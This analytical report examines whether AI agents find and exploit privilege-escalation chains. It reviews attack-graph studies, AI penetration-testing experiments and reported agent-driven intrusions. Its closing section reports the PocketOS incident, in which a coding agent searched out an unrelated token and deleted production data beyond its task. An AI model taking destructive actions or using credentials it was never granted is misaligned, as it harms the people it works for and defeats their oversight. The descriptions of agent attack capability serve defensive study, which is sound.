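On 18 October 1995, one user let everyone change a file that controlled who could log in as him. This added two paths to root, and the effort to reach root fell by 27% under the total-memory measure and 8% under the memoryless measure. The same mistake added one path to the administrators' group. Total-memory effort to reach that group fell by 5%, but memoryless effort rose by 13%. Adding a path can therefore raise memoryless effort in a real graph, as the formulas allow.

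A worse mistake in August 1995 gave nearly 600 users a new means of attack and added 3,445 paths to the administrators' group. Memoryless effort more than doubled, so anyone watching only that number would have thought security had greatly improved. There were too many paths for the researchers to calculate total-memory effort for that day.

Counting paths would have revealed the August mistake but missed the most serious change for root. In March 1996 several direct attacks on root became possible for everyone, and both effort measures fell by 98%. Other changes on the same day closed some paths, so the number of paths to root stayed the same. The effort along the shortest route changed only three times across both targets in the whole period, which is too rarely to be much use for daily monitoring.

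Ortalo and colleagues preferred the total-memory measure whenever they could calculate it, and they say it fell every time security got worse. Two entries in their list of events don't fit. According to the list, two direct attacks on root stopped working on 13 June 1996, yet total-memory effort fell by 28%. Six days later, one of those attacks became possible again, and the effort rose by 16%. The formulas rule out both results if these were the only changes, so the descriptions may be wrong or something else may have changed on those days.

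The experiment is good evidence about how the measures react to changes in a graph, but much weaker evidence about whether they predict attacks. The researchers call the success rates they assigned "rather arbitrary", and they didn't compare their results with real intrusions because they considered these too rare for the purpose. In the later slides *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche describe the two types of attacker as extremes and ask how a real one would behave. They also call for real data and list persistence and collusion as unresolved problems.

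A company could therefore use METF to compare its own system before and after a change. It would have much less reason to trust an estimate that A needs 80 units of effort to reach P, particularly if the success rates were based on experience with human attackers.

### Obscurity and controls that block

The formulas don't include a point at which the attacker gives up, so if a path exists, the chance of success approaches 100% as effort increases. In this model, a reachable path is therefore exploitable in practice when a searcher has unlimited effort and nobody can stop the search. Obscurity raises the effort needed but leaves the path in place, while a control that blocks removes a step, so further attempts achieve nothing.

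In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished protections that enough effort can defeat from those that a systematic search may be logically unable to defeat, however long it continues. They call the effort needed to get past a protection its *work factor*, which is to be compared with an attacker's resources. For example, there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in under half a second.

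Their principle of *open design* is that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. The token route has both kinds of protection. If T is long and random, A can't realistically guess it, so B's requirement for T is a strong control against anyone who doesn't have it. But the old file protects T only by being hard to notice, and once A opens it, B's control no longer stops A.

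If somebody cancels T, B will reject it, and A can't use the token route however many attempts it makes. Moving T to a more obscure file would only increase the number of candidates. With 390 candidates at that step instead of 39, A would need about 196 attempts there on average, which would take less than two hours at 30 seconds each.

Other controls limit the number of attempts. If a system permanently locked A out after three wrong attempts at any step, A would have a 3 in 39 chance at each step and a 1 in 28,561 chance of completing all four. But opening the wrong file in R doesn't count as a failed login. If the lock covered only the last two steps, A's chance would be 1 in 169. A lock that reset every hour would only slow A down, because A would get another three attempts each time.

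The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* claims that protections which only slow an attack "crumble" against a machine that never gets tired. Carlini and colleagues make the weaker claim that such protections may become considerably weaker. On the figures used here, the stronger claim fits a route that gives feedback at every step and has little monitoring, but not one that gives no feedback until the end or one where each attempt carries a 5% risk of being stopped.

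A control that blocks a path can also contain mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an attacker who can't defeat a protection by systematic search may still look for an implementation error, and that it is very hard to estimate how long that search will take. If a flaw made B accept cancelled tokens, the token route would stay open after T was cancelled.

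## Why long escalation chains were left in place

The first two steps of the argument are that escalation chains are common in large systems and that organisations tolerated them because people rarely found them. The evidence that the chains are common is much better than the evidence about why organisations tolerated them.

### How common the chains are

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. Arrows in their graph led from each machine to every account that logged in to it, because an intruder who controlled the machine could act as those users. Arrows also led from accounts to the groups they belonged to, and from both accounts and groups to the machines they could administer.

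The researchers randomly picked 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to during that period. From 981 of them, an intruder could take over more than 1,000 others. This count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder can wait for them. In another test, on 100 machines, the researchers assumed that an intruder could exploit a login only at the moment it happened. From the median starting machine, an intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

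Dunagan and colleagues studied a single organisation, although they expected many others to be similar. They also counted machines of every kind, and a thousand ordinary desktops may include nothing as important as the production administrator, P.

Some later figures are about full administrative control. Many companies manage their accounts, groups and machines with Microsoft's Active Directory, which divides them into domains. SpecterOps (2025) reports that on average more than 70% of the users in a domain have at least one path to "Tier Zero", the accounts and systems that control everything else. The figure comes from a datasheet for a product that finds such paths, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management 2026* (SpecterOps, 2026) cites Entro Labs research that found that over 5.5% of the non-human accounts on Amazon's cloud were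 full administrators. If the deployment token, T, belonged to one of these accounts, the coding agent, A, could skip the build service.

None of these figures includes chain length, and some chains are certainly short. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes companies where every user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. The firm also says it often sees top-level servers that any signed-in user could take over because of a weakness in an old Windows sign-in protocol. The evidence therefore supports step 1 of the argument well for chains in general, but long chains could be a small share of them.

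The number of paths can mislead too. SpecterOps uses cities joined by roads to show how fast it grows, where three cities give 6 paths and ten give 3,628,800. These totals assume a road between every pair of cities and count only routes that visit every city. The *Heat-ray* graph was much sparser, with about one arrow for every 27,000 possible ones. Paths also share arrows, so a company may be able to close many paths at once. Dunagan and colleagues calculated that the first 78 repairs would cut the number of sampled machines that led to over 1,000 others from 981 to 453.

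### Unused permissions and leaked secrets

A much larger study, from March 2026, instead measured how many permissions go unused. Oso and the data-security firm Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Even among workers who used any of their permissions, 83% of permissions went unused. Both firms sell products for controlling access, and Oso acknowledges that the data come from companies that already invest in such tools.

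Many of the 96% of permissions that go unused probably belong to people who never open the software. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4 in 100 workers do anything in most applications over 90 days. If those four used 17% of their permissions and everyone held about the same number, overall use would be about 0.7%, not 4%. The figures are consistent if active workers hold about a quarter of all permissions. For an agent that takes over an active worker's access, the more relevant figure is the 83% of permissions that active workers leave unused.

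The study shows that companies grant far more access than people use, which leaves many permissions from which escalation chains can form. But unused permissions are not the same as escalation chains. A permission to delete old newsletters may sit unused for years and lead nowhere. A's permission to read the repository, R, is used every day, and the token route starts with it. The study wouldn't count T among A's permissions, because nobody granted it to A. It also counts a right that somebody needs once a year as unused in most 90-day periods.

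A forgotten token in an old file may well still work. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed passwords, keys and tokens, retests the ones it found in earlier years. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* says that over 64% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The figure was nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of those still working then stopped working during the year.

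The 64% excludes secrets that had already stopped working by 2022, and a working secret doesn't necessarily give access to anything important. But T is in a place where secrets are likely to be found. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. About 28% of the incidents it studied began outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff often paste a credential because somebody needs it urgently. The ticket system, S, is another such tool.

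### Why nobody removed them

A company might leave the token route open because nobody knows what else uses T, while P stays safe because nobody opens the old file. In this case, the chain survived for a different reason than it did no harm. The argument depends on obscurity explaining the lack of harm.

In many cases nobody could see the chain. Dunagan and colleagues blamed a lack of tools that show when reasonable local decisions add up to an unacceptable risk. In their example, the presenter for a demonstration hasn't been chosen yet, so an administrator gives a large existing group control of the demonstration machine and forgets to revoke that control afterwards. SpecterOps similarly says that at the companies where every user could administer every workstation, nobody noticed because the users never exercised the access.

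That case gives step 2 some support, since ordinary use would have exposed the problem but no such use occurred. But those employees never searched for a route, because they had no reason to. Cyera's claim that human behaviour put a "natural ceiling" on the risk has the same weakness. The study measured what people used, and we can't learn much about how hard an application's chains are to find from workers who never open it.

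Companies close some chains once somebody shows them, but invisibility doesn't fully explain why chains were left in place. SpecterOps says that its customers often cut their exposure at Tier Zero by over 30% in the first 30 days, and that about six months in it had its first customer with no such paths left. Digitalisation World's *Persistent security gaps in hybrid identity systems* reports that users of a free scanner from Semperis, another security vendor, improved their scores by 21 points on average after following its advice. The average first score was 61 out of 100, so many weaknesses probably remained. The scores measure separate weaknesses, not chains, and the SpecterOps figures come from customers who had paid to find the problem. Even in these motivated groups, problems often remained after companies had seen them.

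Long escalation chains were left in place partly because repairs can break things. SpecterOps warns that removing a path from a system the business depends on can cause an outage. It says many organisations avoid the settings that would fix the old sign-in protocol because they worry about compatibility. Replacing a secret carries the same risk. In Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a writer from GitGuardian advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before changing it. If T also runs the company's nightly build, cancelling it may stop the build.

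Another reason is that ownership is divided. The developers own R, another team may run the build service, B, and a third may decide who holds the role P, so none of them sees the whole token route as its own problem. SpecterOps commissioned a survey of 541 security decision-makers at organisations with at least 10,000 employees. Identity management reported to the security department at 52% of the organisations and to IT at 48%, with the work spread over several teams. SpecterOps concludes that in many enterprises no single team fully owns the problem. GitGuardian likewise says the most common reason old secrets stay valid is that security teams have no workable, repeatable process for dealing with them.

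Staff may also know about a weakness and lack the time to fix it. In the SpecterOps survey, 36% of respondents named a shortage of trained people to check and fix findings. Quest's *The state of hybrid Active Directory cyber resilience*, based on 430 of the firm's customers and other Active Directory users, reports that IT staff overwhelmingly know how to improve their security but don't always get the resources and support to do so.

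Finally, a company may trust some other control to stop an intruder. One SpecterOps writer says that around 80% of clients at first dismiss an attack path because "that account is vaulted", meaning its password is kept in a protected store. The writer objects that an intruder can take over a session after the login, when the vault no longer helps. Companies may also trust their monitoring, though many have little reason to. A survey of more than 1,000 professionals for the vendor Cayosoft found that only 17% of organisations effectively monitor sensitive changes in Active Directory, according to BetaNews' *Most enterprise hybrid Active Directory environments have critical vulnerabilities*.

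That remark about vaults is the closest thing here to direct evidence of why defenders leave a known chain in place. It is an estimate by one consultant, who cites a security control, not obscurity, as the reason. The surveys cover what makes identity risk hard to manage, but none covers why a team left a particular chain in place, so there is no direct evidence that defenders relied on people not finding it.

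There are hints that some organisations relied on obscurity. An engineer at a printing company, quoted in Semperis' *Purple Knight Report*, had thought he was doing a pretty good job until a scan gave him a D-minus, and added that "we haven't been breached". Someone who reasons this way is relying, perhaps without realising it, on attackers not having found the weaknesses. Triage could also lead organisations to rely on obscurity. In the SpecterOps survey, 65% of organisations ranked the paths they found by risk score or impact, and a long, awkward chain could score low because few attackers would complete it.

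Better evidence may already exist inside companies. SpecterOps recommends recording what share of known paths a company has repaired, accepted or deferred. If teams also recorded why they accepted each path, someone could count how often it was because they thought nobody would find it.

### People who did find them

The strongest evidence against step 2 is that searching for chains stopped being slow, manual work years ago. SpecterOps' BloodHound, first released in 2016, collects a directory's accounts, groups and permissions and searches the resulting graph for paths. Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise* notes that penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, have used the free version for years. For a chain that lies wholly inside Active Directory, ordinary software can do the persistent search described earlier without an AI agent.

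Defenders could also use automated path discovery. By 2026, 54% of the organisations in the SpecterOps survey were using it. The share among all companies is probably lower, because the survey covered only large organisations and its sponsor sells the software. Still, a company that has run such a tool and left a path open can't say that nobody could see the path.

Companies were already working on the problem before the tools arrived. Microsoft published advice on one important type of credential theft in 2012, and in 2014 introduced a design for keeping powerful accounts separate from ordinary machines. According to SpecterOps, organisations spent millions of dollars and years of effort on a strict version of this design, and only a couple of those environments remain in active use. This suggests that the chains stayed in place because removing them was complex and expensive, more than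 because organisations judged that attackers wouldn't find them.

Skilled people have also completed chains that crossed from one system to another. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes an intrusion into Microsoft itself by a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group took over an old test-environment account that had no second login check. From there it reached an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and it used that application to get into a very small percentage of the company's email accounts. Microsoft (2024) dates the start of the intrusion to late November 2023 and its detection to 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks later.

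Like the token route, the chain depends on something old that nobody had switched off. Microsoft says its current rules would require the missing login check if the same team set up the test environment today. This suggests that rules for new environments had not been applied to the old one, and that the chain remained more because of poor upkeep than because Microsoft expected attackers to miss it.

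Microsoft also said it was changing how it balanced security and business risk because, with state-funded attackers, "the traditional sort of calculus is simply no longer sufficient". It didn't say that obscurity was part of that calculus. If it was, human attackers had already undermined the calculus before AI agents could have been responsible.

Professional testers routinely search repositories for credentials. On one engagement, SpecterOps' team spent a few days going through a client's repositories because it had often found cloud credentials in such places before, but this time it found nothing useful. On another, the team started from an ordinary employee's account and gained full control of a cloud backup service, although the client had deliberately kept that service's logins separate from its directory.

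These cases show that people can find long chains, but not how often they do. Intruders who give up rarely appear in reports, and vendors choose their best stories to publish. A foreign intelligence service can put skilled staff on one company for weeks, but it has no interest in most companies. A design studio may have had a chain as bad as Microsoft's that no capable person ever looked for.

This suggests a better version of step 2, in which chains often did no harm because few people with the necessary skill spent time on any one system, even if those who did could often find a way through. The argument can still hold, because an agent that made skilled attention easy to get would remove the protection whether a chain was hard to find or just unexamined. But the company's own agent would then have to be good at finding chains, and much would depend on how its skill compared with that of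 the people who had never looked.

### Which chains obscurity protected

After 2016, obscurity did little to protect chains inside a single directory from anyone who could run BloodHound there. It also did little to protect secrets in public code, which anyone can search. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file doesn't help much, because the project's history keeps the old version, and attackers have known this for years.

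Escalation chains that cross between systems were probably harder to spot than those within one system, which helps explain why they were left in place. BloodHound at first drew Active Directory and Microsoft's cloud identity service as separate graphs. When SpecterOps added arrows linking accounts that companies synchronise between the two, environments that had shown no path to a top-level administrator "suddenly had many". Those paths already existed, but attackers and defenders who relied on the tool would not have seen them.

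The token route is another of these cross-system chains. SpecterOps (2026) now also models which repositories and workflows someone can influence and what those can reach downstream, so mapping tools are beginning to cover the path from source code to production. Someone still has to find T in the old file, but a secret scanner or a tester with a few days to spare might do it, so the file's misleading name protects P mainly from people who aren't looking for tokens.

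If obscurity has protected anything on the way to P, it is most likely the ticket route. To learn whether the other team's automation, H, would act on a comment from A, somebody has to read how it works or try it. That knowledge is specific to one company, so an outsider can't bring it from an earlier target. A searcher needs to understand how several teams' systems behave together, which few people have had a reason to learn.

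## How well AI agents find permission paths

The third step of the argument is that AI agents find escalation chains. Most of the evidence comes from agents that researchers or intruders told to search, so it can't show whether the coding agent, A, would look for a chain while repairing code. But an agent that fails to find a long chain when searching is its only task is unlikely to come across one by accident.

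What the agent knew at the start also matters. An agent that reaches the production administrator, P, may have worked out the route itself, or somebody may have given it a map and a list of routes to try. Step 3 requires agents that work out the route themselves.

### Ten professionals and a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each participant had an account with a student's permissions. A's position is similar, since A also has a legitimate but minor account inside a large organisation.

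The researchers built a new system, ARTEMIS, for the test. A supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents, and a separate module checks what they find. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers and a mixture of five models as supervisor. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness. The mixed version submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) were valid, and came second overall, behind one person. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only six were valid, and it came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also running GPT-5, outscored only two people. Three other systems found nothing. Two of them refused the task, so their results are weak evidence of their ability.

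The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Their comparison uses the version that came seventh, which cost about $18 an hour.

ARTEMIS did best where the work was systematic. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS started a helper to investigate while the main search continued, with up to eight helpers running at once. One of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server whose management page wouldn't open in a modern browser. No professional got into that server, although six had found the same weakness in a newer one.

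ARTEMIS did worst with graphical pages. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page, reported some minor faults in the same device and moved on. It also reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them at least once, in runs of up to two hours. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. This weakens step 3, because the next step in an obscure chain is hard to recognise.

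The study doesn't measure escalation chains directly, since a weakness earned points regardless of where it led. But Lin and colleagues noticed that the best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on to something else. On the token route, an agent like ARTEMIS might report the deployment token, T, without trying it on the build service, B. The study's scoring may have encouraged ARTEMIS to move on by rewarding each finding separately.

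Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13, and most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's results. A single search, by a person or an agent, can therefore miss most of the weaknesses in a system.

The participants had ten hours, whereas a professional test usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the results don't measure the risk of being caught. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run, so the second-place finish may have been partly luck.

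### A practice network with planted weaknesses

Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a public practice network maintained by the security firm Orange Cyberdefense. It has five machines in three domains, and its planted weaknesses include excessive rights over accounts and groups, so it tests permission chains more directly than the university network did. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that getting from a first login to full control typically takes three to seven different techniques in sequence.

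In 2025, Happe and Cito tested five models on GOAD. According to dos Santos, their program was the first to take over accounts there without human help, but the models went "down rabbit holes" and the program lost information between the part that planned and the part that acted.

The 2026 results look far better. In tests by dos Santos, nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, each started with an ordinary user's login and gained full control of all three domains. The median time ranged from 118 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 182 for Claude Opus 4.6. A run cost about $72 to $125.

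However, the models had a lot of help from NeuroSploit, the program that ran them. It supplied 22 specialist agents, each with written instructions for one part of an attack, and seven playbooks, each setting out the stages of a whole chain. Three of the models also attacked the network without NeuroSploit, with the same login and basic tools, and a description of the network's layout. The table gives the share of 14 types of planted weakness that each model covered.

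| Model | With NeuroSploit | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 21% |

On its own, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 25% of the stages in the seven chains. It never attempted four of them and kept to simpler, more familiar methods.

The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can follow a route somebody has written down. The scores in the right-hand column are better evidence for step 3. They are much lower, although they improve with each version. GPT-6 Astra, the fastest model, was not run without the program.

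Even the right-hand column overstates what the models worked out for themselves. All three mapped the network with BloodHound, which built the permission graph for them. That left the models to run the software, choose among the routes and exploit them.

GOAD's weaknesses are also public, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. If the models had memorised the answers, they should have done better than 21% to 54% when working alone. But memorisation could explain part of the improvement between versions, because newer models may have been trained on more text about the network. A private network with the same kinds of weakness would be a better test.

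The results also need independent repetition, because one person wrote the program and ran the tests. They can't be used to measure the rate of progress since Happe and Cito's test, because the models, the supporting software and the measures of success all changed.

Working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 made four rounds of password guesses that would have locked accounts on a real network, and the lockouts could have alerted staff.

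dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, argues that agents can follow long chains reliably if they store what they learn in a graph database and not just in the text the model works from. In the paper's demonstration, a single query returned a path of eight steps. But the author had already loaded the whole graph, which was synthetic, so no agent discovered the path. The demonstration leaves open how reliably a model could build the graph from what it finds, and the paper treats that as outside its scope.

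AISI built a longer test, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five. The completed attacks still show that an agent can carry out a long sequence of actions, but not necessarily that it can find a chain of 32 arrows, since many steps in an attack, such as looking for machines, give the attacker no new access. The simulation also had no active defenders.

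### Finding a token in an old file

The token route depends on A noticing T in an old file in the repository, R. GitGuardian tested almost exactly this, as one of its writers describes for Help Net Security. The test used ARTEX, an open-source program in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out an attack. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, in configuration files, side branches and the record of past changes. They sometimes asked the agent to look for exposed secrets and sometimes asked it only to assess the repository's security.

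The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions didn't mention credentials. It also recovered a key that the next change to the code had removed. A misleading file name would probably do little to hide T from an agent this thorough.

The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test didn't cover the next arrow, from T to B. It also didn't compare the agent with people or with an ordinary secret scanner, which might have found all nine. The agent had no scanner, so the result shows that an agent set to assess a repository can find secrets without special tools, but not that agents find secrets existing software would miss.

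### Intrusions that used agents

In real attacks, the attacker faces working defences and systems whose layout is unknown, which most tests lack. But investigators have to infer how much a language model decided from the traces the attack left.

@IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), a Japanese account of an analysis by the security firm Sysdig, describes an attack on a company's Amazon cloud on 28 November 2025. The attacker found a working key in publicly readable storage and had administrator rights about eight minutes later. The key's account had limited rights but could modify a small cloud program, which gave the attacker a way to create administrator credentials. This chain closely resembles the one SpecterOps offered as a representative scenario. Amazon said its services had "operated as designed", in a reply quoted in HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record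 Time*. The attacker therefore seems to have exploited a bad combination of permissions rather than a flaw in Amazon's software.

Sysdig has good but indirect evidence that a language model took part, including the style of the code, a session named after Claude, and attempts to use account numbers that didn't exist. These signs suggest that a model wrote the code and perhaps chose some of the steps. But a person who already knew this kind of route could have picked it and used the model to carry it out quickly.

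According to @IT, the attacker took over five user accounts and six roles, and used the roles in 14 sessions. These add up to the reported 19 identities only if each session counts separately, and counting each role once gives 11.

Microsoft disclosed an even faster case in November 2026. According to Help Net Security, an agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret, signed in as that application and began taking data from the victim's key store, all within five minutes. When one batch of requests failed for a technical reason, the agent corrected the mistake and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The recovery matters more than the speed, because a fixed script would probably have stopped at the error.

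The article attributes the attack to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) says the five-minute figure is the time for one observed case, not an average.

An agent that searches all of GitHub can also pick the easiest victim. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025, so a short chain is nearly always open somewhere. The case shows how quickly an agent can complete a short chain, but not how long it would need to find one in a particular company.

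### Many targets, little stealth

Reports of ARTEX's use since it appeared in July 2026 give a better idea of how widely agents can search. The security firm CrowdStrike found that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days (Help Net Security, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of them. A human operator steered the agents at key decision points, so even these nine cases aren't evidence that agents can find permission paths by themselves.

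Other operators intervened less. Researchers at Check Point, another security firm, found ten ARTEX installations with publicly readable databases, which showed the attackers' instructions. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes one campaign against cryptocurrency targets in which operators set 292 objectives and then gave no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings. The campaign earned nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft.

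ARTEMIS made a similar mistake with its false logins. In dos Santos's tests, about a third of the false findings by models working alone came from mistaking an error for a success. Step-by-step feedback makes a long chain quick to search, but an agent that misreads replies benefits less from it. If A mistook a refusal from B for a success, it might stop before reaching P.

The ARTEX reports fit the idea that permission chains often did no harm because few skilled people spent time on any one system. An operator now needs only to state a goal. The Cloud Security Alliance says ARTEX has let criminals with few resources carry out complex chains of attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The cryptocurrency campaign shows that an agent's work isn't always skilled, but it took so few resources that somebody could pursue 292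 objectives at once.

Some operators also ask agents to work out what a credential can reach. Amazon captured records of ARTEX campaigns from October and early November 2026, and Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that one set of instructions told agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. A company that has never checked this for its own credentials may know less about them than an intruder does.

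These searches are easy to see. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a campaign in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such programs "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may not. Despite being so visible, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

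Decoys may work better against agents than against people, because agents interact with almost everything they find. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, an account of Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX, reports that false systems and planted credentials reduced attack traffic and gave accurate warnings. A fake token in R would be an easy way to learn that A, or someone directing it, had started trying what it found.

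### When automation is not an agent's search

Microsoft calls attacks by another group, Storm-3168, "agentic-driven". According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the group used one stolen application identity for more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours, and a second for more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. Microsoft inferred automation from the timing, the division of tasks and the overlapping use of sign-in tokens. A fixed script could leave the same traces, so they don't show that a language model chose the route.

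Sysdig had earlier found written reasoning in the group's code, which suggests the use of a model. But the case provides little evidence about escalation chains, because the destructive operations relied on roles that the stolen identity already held. Storm-3168 could do most of the damage with permissions alone, though locks on some resources blocked part of it.

The discovery work was also slow, at about one operation every three minutes. A person could match that pace, though perhaps not for 15 hours without a break, so if agents were responsible, their advantage in this case was stamina.

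An attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise in October 2026 did involve escalation. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that a stolen credential for a backup service let attackers sign in to the systems of at least 162 customers. At one customer, a second ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role, then added passwords to two other applications. Microsoft later linked the attack to Storm-0940's use of ARTEX. But the published accounts don't establish whether an agent discovered that the application could promote itself or a person already knew.

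*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes what may be the longest chain, in a case it connects with the security firm Barracuda. According to the paper, the attack began with an unused cloud key, passed through several systems and tokens, and took over about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anybody detected it. If this is right, the attack used the token route on a larger scale. But the case is weak evidence, because the paper relies on an unnamed technology commentator and doesn't list the steps.

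### Chain length and the missing comparison

The chains in the better-documented intrusions are short. Counted in the same way as the token route, they have three or four arrows:

```
Microsoft's case:  attacker → public code → secret → key store
Sysdig's case:     attacker → public storage → key → cloud program → administrator
Token route:       A → R → T → B → P
```

So intruders using agents have taken only minutes to complete chains at least as long as the token route. GitGuardian's test also suggests that T would not stay hidden in the old file for long. Step 3 has good support for routes that start from a forgotten secret and continue through ordinary cloud permissions, at least when somebody directs the agent to search.

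The ticket route has three arrows, but the evidence that an agent could find it is much weaker. A would have to work out how another team's automation, H, responds to comments. None of the tests and intrusions described here clearly required an agent to work out anything similar. This gap is serious because obscurity is most likely to have protected routes of this kind.

None of these studies compares agents with both people and ordinary graph software on the same permission graph. Lin and colleagues compared agents with people, but counted weaknesses rather than permission paths. The GOAD tests compared models with and without playbooks, but had no human participants and let every model use BloodHound.

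A better experiment would copy a real company's accounts and permissions into a closed environment and replace working credentials with harmless ones. The researchers would first map as many chains as they could, including those that pass through files, tickets and other teams' automation. Professionals, graph software and agents would then start from the same minor account, without seeing that map. Some of the agents should also have graph software, since real attackers could give it to them.

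The researchers would record which chains each searcher completed, how many links each chain had, and how many attempts it took. A monitoring team that didn't know the schedule would try to stop the searches. The researchers would run each agent several times to see whether it finds the same chains every time or a different subset, as each of the ten professionals did.

If graph software alone found nearly all the chains, agents would add little to a danger that has existed since 2016. Step 3 would be best supported if agents completed chains across several systems, and these were chains that the software couldn't detect and that professionals missed when given the same time. If agents found the exposed secrets but not the routes through other teams' automation, a company would have good reason to remove T at once, but the case for treating the ticket route the same way would still depend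 on a guess about H.

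## Whether agents use paths they were not asked to use

An agent that can find an escalation chain may still not use it. In GitGuardian's test, for example, the model declined to use the credentials it had found. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs its own evidence about how often agents take such paths unasked. Tests that tell an agent to attack something mainly measure its ability to do so.

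In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, which proposes access rules for agents, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". They make this assumption to limit the scope of their work and don't present it as a finding. They define escalation as any action beyond the minimum that a user's request requires, so the definition also covers an agent that oversteps without outside influence. Their rules stopped every attack in their tests and might also stop some spontaneous overstepping, but they tested the rules only against attacks.

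An incident in April 2026 suggests that the assumption is wrong, so a company may need to worry about the coding agent, A, even where no outsider can influence what A reads.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

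Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential mismatch, a conflict between login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token for this, so it searched and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could also delete storage. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data and its recent backups.

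Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's records could hardly show what the agent had been told, so he was probably relying on Crane for this. The staging task, the mismatch and the unrelated file also come from Crane's account, which press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* mostly repeat.

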